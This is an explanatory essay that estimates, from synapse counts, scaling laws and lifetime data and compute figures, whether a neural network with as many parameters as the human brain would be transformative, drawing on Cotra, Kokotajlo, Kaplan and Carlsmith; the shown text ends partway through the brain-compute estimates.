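# Would an AI model with as many parameters as the human brain be transformative? How to estimate it from scaling laws

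## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates the brain. It passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The brain's usual counterpart to a parameter is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell acts on another and whose strength changes as an animal learns. The mathematician Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, puts the human brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the largest current artificial networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. The brain's count is therefore 100 to 10,000 times larger, but the gap has shrunk fast. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, estimate that today's largest networks are at least a million times bigger than those of the late 1990s. Some forecasters treat the point where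 the two counts meet as a landmark, because they think a network as large as the brain, with decades' worth of experience to learn from, might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving), traced an older form of the idea in an interview with Filan (2021) to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once a machine of that power cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that they left out the large cost of finding the brain's program, which somebody would still have to do even with a computer fast enough to run it. AI developers now find programs through training,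 and in 2020 Cotra wrote a report of more than 200 pages to estimate what that would cost. She announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were still in flux.

### A small network and its loss

A small network might guess whether an animal is a dog or a cat from its weight and snout length. Both measurements go to two intermediate units. Each unit multiplies each measurement by a separate number, adds the products and a third number, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A final unit combines the two results using three more numbers and converts the total into a probability that the animal is a dog. Each of the three units has three adjustable numbers, so the network has nine parameters.

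Before training, the nine parameters are random numbers, so the network's guesses are useless. Training consists of showing the network examples labeled with the right answer and, after each one, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that answer more probable. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes the same process with a million labeled photographs and a small change to the network's wiring after each one.

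Loss measures how bad the network's guesses are. The usual kind, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over many examples. If the animal is a dog, a network that gave "dog" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that example. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 10% it is 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

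A language model does this with text by predicting the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. There were 50,257 possible tokens at each step, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about one in twenty. No model can reach a loss of zero on text, because human writing is not fully predictable.

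A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Researchers measure the total computation used in training in FLOP, and the speed of a computer (or, by analogy, a brain) in FLOP per second. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues count about six FLOP per parameter for every training token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters. One training pass over 23 billion tokens would use roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP for a model of that size.

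A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many such training runs, that gives a model's loss from its parameter count, training data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve, by about 5% for each doubling in size when data and compute were not limiting. These formulas are less well established than the word "law" suggests. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that they lack the centuries of precise experiment behind the laws of physics, that their exponents can shift with how engineers prepare the data, and that their form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Applying them to a network with 10^14 to 10^15 parameters also requires a long extrapolation, because that network would be some 70,000 to 700,000 times larger than the largest that Kaplan and colleagues trained.

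### Four premises

The argument for the brain-sized network runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a network of some 10^14 to 10^15 adjustable connections.
2. Size and training time are the variables that matter most to what a network can do.
3. A network equal to the brain in both could, after a few years of working out details, do human intellectual work.
4. AI that can do human intellectual work would be transformative.

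If all four hold, a forecaster only has to work out when someone will be able to afford such a network and add a few years.

The best-known statement of the argument is *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2021. He gives the argument to an invented speaker called Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon. Shorty observes that the biggest network at the time is a thousandth of the size of the brain and that networks are growing fast. Once there is enough compute to train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime, a point Kokotajlo calls the human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL) milestone, Shorty argues that human-level AI should be possible in principle and that the remaining details should take no more than a few years to work out. Shorty's opponent, Longs, replies that nobody knows what the key variables are.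 Brains learn from far less data than artificial networks do, for reasons that are still unclear, and evolution needed billions of generations to produce them, so engineers might have to repeat some of that search.

Kokotajlo claims much less than Shorty does. He defends the milestone by analogy with powered flight and calls the analogy "weak evidence". He mainly argues against inferring from the brain's complexity or efficiency that transformative AI must be far off. In his notes he acknowledges that he has not explained why size and training time should be the key variables, and that he has deliberately left both terms vague. The vagueness matters because different ways of measuring "training time" put the milestone at very different points.

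Premise 2 has some support from other work. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on a model's shape. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. But their evidence covers only one family of designs and one task, predicting text. It does not show that size and training time would outweigh everything else in a comparison between a language model and a brain, which differ in much more than shape.

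Premise 3 is a forecast about how hard it will be to find a working design. Kokotajlo expects the search to get easier as researchers have more parameters and more training time to use. If a brain-sized network with a lifetime of training turns out to be too hard to get right, they can try again with ten times as much of each. The premise is easy to misread as saying that any network will start to think if it is large enough, which Kokotajlo rejects. The "few years" in the premise is a guess that can't be derived from the number of synapses in the brain.

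Wright and colleagues use the same synapse count to support a different conclusion. They suggest that human-like intelligence may *require* many more than 10^12 parameters, since the brain has about 10^14 synapses and its neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. They consider figures of 10^15, 10^18 and even 10^21. Shorty's argument needs a brain-sized parameter count to be sufficient, whereas Wright and colleagues propose that it may be necessary. Either claim could be true without the other. A machine might do most human work with a hundredth of the brain's connections, and a machine with ten times as many connections as the brain might still lack something essential.

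Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied to Kokotajlo in the comments on the essay. He argued that a network the size of the brain or somewhat smaller may well suffice, but that estimates of how much training it needs should come from scaling laws rather than the length of a human lifetime.

The dispute is therefore more about training than size. Cotra's report estimates the training computation both ways. Her "lifetime anchor" starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 and, after some adjustment, comes to about 10^28 FLOP, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute. Her "neural network anchors" also start from the brain but estimate the amount of training from measured trends in machine learning. Their central values run from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, which is ten thousand to a billion times the lifetime estimate.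 The spread in these values comes mostly from horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

Current practice is already closer to Shah's view. By Mordecki's figures, language models train on about 10^13 words or tokens, while a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. Models much smaller than the brain long ago passed a human lifetime's worth of text. Nobody has built the system Shorty describes, and anyone who could afford to build it would have little reason to stop training at a lifetime's worth of data.

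### What would count as transformative

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete tests, and meeting any one of them would probably be enough. The first is that AI fulfils all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. The second is that AI can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. The third is that a technology built around AI,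 such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is the main cause of the transition.

In her interview with Filan, Cotra describes TAI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this definition requires. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that it reminds people of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing, which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The definition is still somewhat imprecise. *The Transformative Potential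 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes the objection that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about a change on that scale.

Cotra links a brain-sized network's ability to this kind of impact through what she calls a virtual human, a program that can do whatever a human worker could do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She argues that many copies of it would be sufficient for a transformation, though not quite necessary. Premise 4, as stated, omits the conditions on price and speed, which matter. For example, a network that matched an engineer but cost a hundred times an engineer's salary to run would be a major scientific achievement with a modest effect on growth.

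The answer would change a great deal if the question were only whether a brain-sized network would reach human level at many tasks. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI progress, compared AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. The gap between Cotra's lifetime anchor and the lowest of her neural-network anchors is just as large. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about brains and scaling laws and still disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the compute needed, because one meant "very useful" and the other "transformative". AI at the 20% mark would fall well short of Karnofsky's test of half the world's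 wages.

Kokotajlo notes that human-level general AI is only one kind of TAI and that sufficiently powerful tools for research and development would also qualify. Such tools have to meet a different bar, and it is not clear whether that bar is lower or higher. Karnofsky builds his forecast around a system of this kind, which he calls PASTA and which could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It might still be unable to manage a shop or comfort a patient, in which case it would not need to match a whole human brain.

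Research, however, is slow work. A network can quickly make a million attempts at telling dogs from cats, but a million attempts at writing a scientific paper would be prohibitively expensive. Karnofsky considers it crucial whether long tasks can be broken into short ones that a model can practise cheaply. Setting the bar at research thus weakens the case for brain size as the target and makes the estimate depend even more on training.

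### The steps of the estimate

The estimate takes the premises in turn and puts numbers on them:

1. Count the brain's adjustable connections and decide how many parameters would match them.
2. Convert decades of human experience into tokens of data and FLOP of compute.
3. Apply the scaling laws to find how much data and compute a model of that size needs, and what loss it would reach.
4. Estimate what a model with that loss can do.
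5. Allow for what evolution built into the brain before any learning began.
6. Give a probability to the scaling laws being wrong, or being the wrong tool for the question.
7. Check the results against the models that developers have built since 2020.

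## Counting the brain's parameters and matching them

The usual figure of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses comes from multiplying the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons by the number of synapses on a "typical" neuron. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives that number as 1,000 to 10,000, so the product is 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14. This is about right, but the method is poor because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are far from typical.

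### Neurons

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the well-known figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

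That disagreement is less than a factor of two, and the location of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, places only 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons, or 19%, in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Small but Mighty*, an article on misconceptions about the cerebellum, places more than 50 billion in the cerebellum. Counts made by sampling thin slices under a microscope are higher for both regions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) collects such counts and gives 19 billion neurons in the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex in humans) for women and 23 billion for men. It also gives 109 billion granule cells, just one type of neuron in the cerebellum, which is more than the 86 billion neurons estimated for the whole brain.

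This last discrepancy hardly matters for a count of synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* notes that granule cells have only a handful of synapses each. The much rarer Purkinje cells of the cerebellum have up to 200,000. At five synapses each, 109 billion granule cells would receive about 5 × 10^11 connections. The 28 million Purkinje cells that Walløe and colleagues list would receive at most 5.6 × 10^12. Together, the two cell types would have about 4% as many synapses as the neocortex.

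A common shortcut for counting the brain's synapses is to multiply synapses per neuron by the number of neurons, which goes wrong when the two figures cover different sets of neurons. BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives 7,000 per neuron, and Wikipedia once multiplied that figure by 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10^14 synapses. AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to a paper that applied it only to the neocortex, which has about 20 billion neurons. Multiplying by 20 billion instead gives 1.4 × 10^14.

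### Synapses

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) counted synapses more directly. It measured the volume of the neocortex in five young men, counted the synapses in small samples under an electron microscope, and scaled the count up to the whole volume. The average was 164 trillion (1.64 × 10^14). Another BioNumbers entry gives 1.5 × 10^14, but it draws on the same 2003 paper as the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron, so it isn't independent of that figure.

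Estimating the number of synapses from the volume of the cortex gives about twice the direct count. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a computer simulation that uses a density of 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex. The regional volumes that Walløe and colleagues report add up to about 437 cubic centimetres of neocortex in women and 514 in men. Multiplying density by volume gives 2.9 to 3.4 × 10^14 synapses. BioNumbers also lists an estimate of 3.6 × 10^14, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but its curators could not find that number in the cited source.

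AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated from the cortex to the whole brain in two ways. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which implies 1.3 times as many synapses in the whole brain as in the cortex. It uses about 44% of the brain's energy, which implies 2.3 times as many. From a count of 1.4 × 10^14 in the cortex, AI Impacts estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. Applying the same multipliers to the volume-based count would give 3.8 to 7.8 × 10^14.

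So the range of 10^14 to 10^15 still holds, though the better evidence is near the bottom of it. A round working figure is 2 × 10^14. The top of the range may describe a young child's brain, since AI Impacts quotes an estimate of 10^15 for a three-year-old, falling to between 1 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 in adults.

A smaller complication is that multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can count each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons, but this is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing connections. The count of 164 trillion avoids the problem, since it comes from synapses seen in tissue.

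Whether a forecaster matches the whole brain or only the cortex makes little difference to the estimate. Using the cortex alone lowers the count by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, or 0.1 to 0.4 powers of ten, which is within the uncertainty of the synapse count. A forecaster might leave out the cerebellum because part of it handles posture, muscle tone and gait, which a program working through a keyboard would not need. However, *Small but Mighty* reports that the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded in evolution alongside the cortical regions that support complex thought, which is a reason to include it.

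### How many parameters a synapse is worth

Treating one synapse as one parameter is a convention. A synapse might hold more or less information than a parameter, and some synapses may hold nothing useful.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely the brain can set a synapse's strength. They used cases in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where a neuron's outgoing fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be equally strong.

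A synapse's strength is hard to measure directly, but it correlates closely with the size of the spine, the small bump on the receiving branch where the synapse sits. Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. In it they found ten pairs of synapses that connected the same axon to the same dendrite, and they added seven pairs from two other animals. The spine heads in each pair were nearly identical in volume, typically varying by 8.3% around their mean, while head volumes across the whole sample differed by a factor of 60. Within that range, an ideal observer could distinguish about 26 sizes, telling them apart 69% of the time. Choosing among 26 sizes takes about 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26.

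This is good evidence that synapses are more than on-off switches, although it comes from very few pairs in one region of a rat's brain. The threshold of 69% is lenient, but raising it to 76% only lowers the result to 23 levels and 4.5 bits.

*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) estimates the information in spine sizes from their spread in published data on several mammals, including humans. On average, it finds 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits in its length. The estimate for volume and area is probably more relevant. In the pairs of spines that Bartol and colleagues studied, neck lengths differed even though both spines had the same history, which suggests that experience does not set length precisely.

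A synapse therefore stores roughly 2 to 5 bits, while developers commonly store a parameter in 16. By bit count alone, a synapse is worth between an eighth and a third of a parameter, which lowers the brain's parameter count by 0.5 to 0.9 powers of ten. The true correction is probably smaller, because much of the 16-bit precision is unneeded. Engineers can often round a trained model's parameters to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss in quality.

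A synapse's location also holds information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats the growth of a new synapse as a choice among possible target sites. A choice among 1,000 sites could store up to 10 bits, in addition to those stored in the synapse's strength. If strength stores 4.7 bits, that would triple each synapse's capacity and raise the parameter count by half a power of ten. These are upper limits for an observer who can inspect every connection. An animal can use only the information its neurons can retrieve through their own signals, which could be much less.

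Some synapses may also be effectively untrained. In *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022) examined more than 2,000 synapses in the visual cortex of adult mice and found that about a quarter lacked the receptors needed to pass on an ordinary signal. The researchers interpret these synapses as a reserve for new learning. Many working synapses are short-lived. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years.

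Removing a quarter of the synapses lowers the count by only 0.1 powers of ten. Even if nine out of ten were untrained, removing them would lower it by one power of ten. It is also unclear whether to correct only the brain's count. A fair comparison would prune both networks or neither, because artificial networks have idle parameters too. Engineers can often delete a large share of them after training without much harm.

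### Whether a neuron is a network

The largest possible correction is for the complexity of individual neurons. Unlike an artificial unit, a real neuron combines signals along its branches before it fires, and some of those combinations are far from simple addition.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complicated a single neuron's behavior is. They sent varied patterns of signals to the synapses of a simulated neuron, a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA, whose response depends on the voltage of the branch around it. When they removed these receptors from the simulation,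 a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The deep networks had millions of parameters, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. If each neuron in the brain counted as one such network, the total parameter count would rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 10^16 and 10^17. This reading of the experiment would support Wright and colleagues, who cited the complexity of neurons when they considered counts of 10^15 and above.

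But it overstates the case. Neurons of the same type share most of their machinery, and experience mainly adjusts the strength and placement of their synapses. To copy a branch's behaviour, an engineer could work out the function once and reuse it in every neuron. The copy would need more computation, which would raise the estimate of the brain's FLOP per second, but few extra parameters.

The size of the imitating network also depends on its design. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, using units whose memory of past input fades slowly. That is about as many parameters as a cortical neuron has synapses. Most of the apparent complexity therefore came from using networks poorly suited to the task, and a correction factor of 1 to 10 looks more reasonable than one of 100 to 1,000.

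Some corrections raise the count and others lower it, and the well-supported ones each change it by less than a factor of ten. One parameter per synapse is therefore a defensible default, though it could be off by perhaps a factor of ten in either direction. A count above 10^16 is justified only if experience separately adjusts the machinery inside each neuron, and none of these measurements shows that it does.

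### Total and active parameters

Counting an AI model's parameters is harder than it used to be. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained used every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest open models now have a different design, called a mixture of experts. Many of their layers contain many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small additional network picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 384 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, leaving the rest unused for that token.

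Such a model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all the parameters learned in training, which a computer must store. The active count includes only the parameters used to process any one token, and it largely determines how much computation each token requires. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish both counts. The table compares three of these models with a brain of 2 × 10^14 synapses.

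| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Synapses per total parameter | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 300 | 5,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 200 | 6,300 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 270 | 5,000 |

Counting only a model's active parameters, rather than all of them, widens the gap to the brain by 1.3 to 1.5 powers of ten. This is a larger shift than almost any correction on the biological side, and forecasters did not have to consider it before sparse models became common.

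Closed models are harder to compare with the brain because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 has been rumoured since 2023 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, but the company has not confirmed this. Elon Musk claimed in late 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, but outsiders cannot check his figures. If these numbers are right, the brain has 30 to 110 times as many parameters as these models.

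A model's total parameter count is the closer match to the brain's synapse count when comparing how much each network can store, because neuroscientists count every synapse, including those that carry no signal at a given moment. The active count, meaning the parameters used on each input, is a better guide to how much work the network does on that input. It also fits more naturally into the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted them to models in which the two counts are the same. A claim that a model has "reached the size of the brain" means little unless it specifies which count it uses.

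### Two systems that reached the brain's count

Engineers matched the brain's count in total parameters several years ago. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes software for training recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or advertisements to show people. The team, most of whom worked for the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, tested the software with a model of 100 trillion parameters.

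Nearly all the parameters of a large recommender are in a lookup table. Every user, video or place has an identifier, and the table holds a short row of adjustable numbers for each one. To predict whether a user will click on an advertisement, the system fetches the rows for their identifiers and passes them to a small ordinary network, which produces a probability. A bigger table needs more memory, but looking up a row takes almost no extra computation. The 100-trillion-parameter model had only 12 million parameters outside the table. Each prediction used those 12 million, about one in every eight million parameters, plus the few rows it fetched.

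The model was also built only to test capacity. Lian and colleagues started from a public record of 44 million advertisement views, which needed a table of only 540 million parameters. To fill a larger one, they added randomly generated identifiers. At 128 numbers per row, 100 trillion parameters make about 780 billion rows, or some 18,000 for every original record. Since each record needs only a few rows, training on the data would have left almost the entire table at its starting values. Lian and colleagues measured how many examples the software could process per second and found that this speed held steady as the table grew. They reported no accuracy for the model at that size, and predictions based on random identifiers would have been useless.

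A smaller model from the same work is more informative, because Lian and colleagues trained it properly. It had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million outside it, and it learned from 3 billion real records of how people responded to short videos over seven days. Given one case where a user took some action and one where the user did not, it ranked the first as more likely about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions are commercially valuable, but they were all the model could produce. Kimi K2.5, which has half as many total parameters, can write software and hold a conversation.

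BaGuaLu is closer to the systems that forecasters have in mind. Ma, He and Qiu (2022) describe it as a method for training very large models on more than 37 million processor cores of China's newest Sunway supercomputer. It was designed for pretrained models, such as language models, which learn general patterns from a large body of data before anyone adapts them to particular tasks. Ma and colleagues trained models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10^18 FLOP per second. They reported that the system could train models of 174 trillion parameters, a number they compared with the number of synapses in a human brain.

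The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that the computer had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain", but Ma and colleagues had claimed only that the number of parameters was similar. Their results concern the software's speed and capacity, and running training steps on a model is very different from training it until it is good at something.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model that used all 174 trillion parameters on every token would need about 10^15 FLOP per token. A machine running at 10^18 FLOP per second could process roughly 1,000 tokens a second, or 30 billion a year. Current language models train on about 10^13 tokens, so training this model on that much data would take more than 300 years. BaGuaLu used a mixture of experts, which shortens training by leaving most parameters unused on each token. But the number of parameters used per token is then well below the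 brain's count, so the model matches the brain only in how many parameters it stores.

Neither system was transformative, and nobody familiar with the details should have expected it to be. The Persia test model was a mostly untouched table attached to a small network that predicted clicks. BaGuaLu demonstrated that a supercomputer could hold a model of that size and run the steps of training. Both systems disprove the crude idea that a certain number of parameters is enough for human-level ability.

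These two systems are much weaker evidence against the argument Kokotajlo gave to Shorty, which requires both a brain-sized network and a lifetime of training. Neither system had anything like a lifetime of training. The 2-trillion-parameter recommender did get real training, on billions of examples, but a network trained to predict the next click may learn only what helps it do that, however many parameters it has. This suggests that the data must also be broad enough to teach the abilities in question, a condition Shorty's two variables leave out.

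## Converting decades of experience into data and compute

Thirty years is 946 million seconds, which forecasters round to 10^9. The amount of data in that span depends on what they count. The table gives four counts for a 30-year-old and compares each with 4 × 10^13 tokens, the largest training set among the recent open models listed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on why people seem to learn from so little data. For the rows in bytes, the comparison uses two bytes per token.

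| Way of counting | What counts as data | Amount in 30 years | Compared with 4 × 10^13 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample a second | Each second, awake or asleep, is one example | 10^9 samples | 40,000 times smaller |
| Words | Only language, heard or read | 3 × 10^8 to 10^9 words | 30,000 to 100,000 times smaller |
| Raw visual input | Everything the optic nerves carry, including repeats | 10^15 to 10^16 bytes | 12 to 160 times larger |
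| Distinct information | Only what gets through the brain's filtering of vision | 10^10 to 10^12 bytes | 100 to 10,000 times smaller |

At two bytes per token, the words of a lifetime take up about 10^9 bytes, so the highest estimate of raw visual data is about ten million times larger. A forecaster can defend the claim that a person learns from 100,000 times less data than a language model if they count only words, or 160 times more if they count raw vision.

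### Samples and words

One sample a second is the simplest choice, but nothing in the brain runs at that fixed rate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers 0.1 to 10 processing steps a second plausible for a model that works at human speed. Her reasons are that a synapse carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, that people speak about 2.5 words a second, and that the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Her range would put the lifetime at 10^8 to 10^10 samples.

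Words are easier to count. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives about 100 million words by age 12, or about 8 million a year. At that rate, a person would hear 250 million in 30 years. Reading for an hour a day from age 12, at four words a second, would add 95 million. *AI Learning Efficiency* uses a deliberately extravagant assumption that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, or 105 million words by age four. Even at that pace, the total after 30 years would be 790 million, still under 10^9.

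Cotra's own comparison credits people with more data. She says GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes of experience. It trained on 300 billion tokens, so each of her lifetimes contains 3 billion, as if someone had read day and night for 32 years. At the more realistic 345 million words per lifetime, GPT-3 trained on about 650 lifetimes' worth.

Counting only the words a child hears leaves out most of the data the child learns from. A child who hears the word "zebra" has usually spent years looking at animals and already knows what kind of thing it might mean, whereas a text-only model has to learn the meaning from other words.

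### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who long led AI research at Meta, made the best-known attempt to estimate how much data people take in through their senses rather than through language. In his 2024 version, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a four-year-old 10^15 bytes. The text used to train a language model came to 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world.

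The calculation multiplies 2 million nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by 16,000 waking hours. The fibre count is sound, at about a million per eye, and the hours are reasonable. The assumed rate of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fibre is weak.

Researchers have measured how much information the retina's output cells transmit in several animals, and all the rates are far lower than LeCun assumed. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, reports averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of cells in guinea pigs, and only about 2 to 3 in rabbits shown flashing spots. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice. If human cells resemble these, LeCun's assumption is between 4 and 40 times too high.

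*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* assumes 10 bits a second per fibre and counts the second eye as adding only 20% more data, because the two eyes see mostly the same scene. This lowers the total from 20 megabytes a second to 1.5. Over LeCun's 16,000 hours, that is about 9 × 10^13 bytes, less than a tenth of his figure. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of about 2 megabytes a second.

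LeCun's more recent figures are close to the corrected ones. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he estimates both a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes. In 2024, his estimate for the child was 50 times his estimate for text. For a 30-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day, the corrected rate gives 10^15 bytes and LeCun's original rate gives 1.3 × 10^16.

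Counting signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells gives an even higher figure. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* multiplies 130 million of these cells by 10 bits a second each and gets 1.5 × 10^17 bytes over 30 years. This estimate assumes the eyes never close and includes signals that the retina discards before they reach the brain, so it is a poor measure of what a person could learn from.

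### Distinct information

Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and the visual system discards most of the signal. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, 10^6 leave it, and 10^4 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Estimates for conscious awareness are 100 bits a second or less. Over 30 years of waking life, that comes to 8 × 10^11 bytes reaching the cortex and at most 8 × 10^9 bytes reaching awareness.

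These figures are very rough proxies for the amount of distinct information. Even a narrow channel can carry the same image of a bedroom wall thousands of times, and the cortex may need details that never reach awareness. The figures are also uncertain. For example, the estimate of 10^6 bits a second leaving the retina is a tenth of what 10 bits a second per fibre would imply.

The choice between raw and distinct information can reverse a comparison. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) compares a three-year-old with the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, which was trained on 22.4 trillion bits of data. It counts one experience per second for 12 hours a day, or 47 million over the child's life. The child has had more data than Llama if an average experience contains more than 474,000 bits. One second of vision contains about 12 million bits at the corrected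 rate for the optic nerves, which gives the child 25 times as much data as Llama. At the rate for the visual cortex, it contains only 10,000 bits, and Llama has had 47 times as much data as the child.

A reader's comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a good reason to distrust the raw count. The commenter estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. Yet people who are blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight, which suggests that people can do without most of those 10^15 bytes. This does not prove that sighted children learn little from vision, because blind people may learn much of the same information through touch, hearing and language.

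For a comparison with language models, 10^9 tokens is a reasonable working figure. It is close to the word count and equals one sample a second for about three decades. It may still be far too low to count everything a person learns from.

### The brain's computing speed

A forecaster can avoid choosing a unit of data by counting the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. But the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so this requires an estimate of how much floating-point arithmetic a computer would need to do the same work. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of making that estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy.

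He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each carry 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effects of each signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

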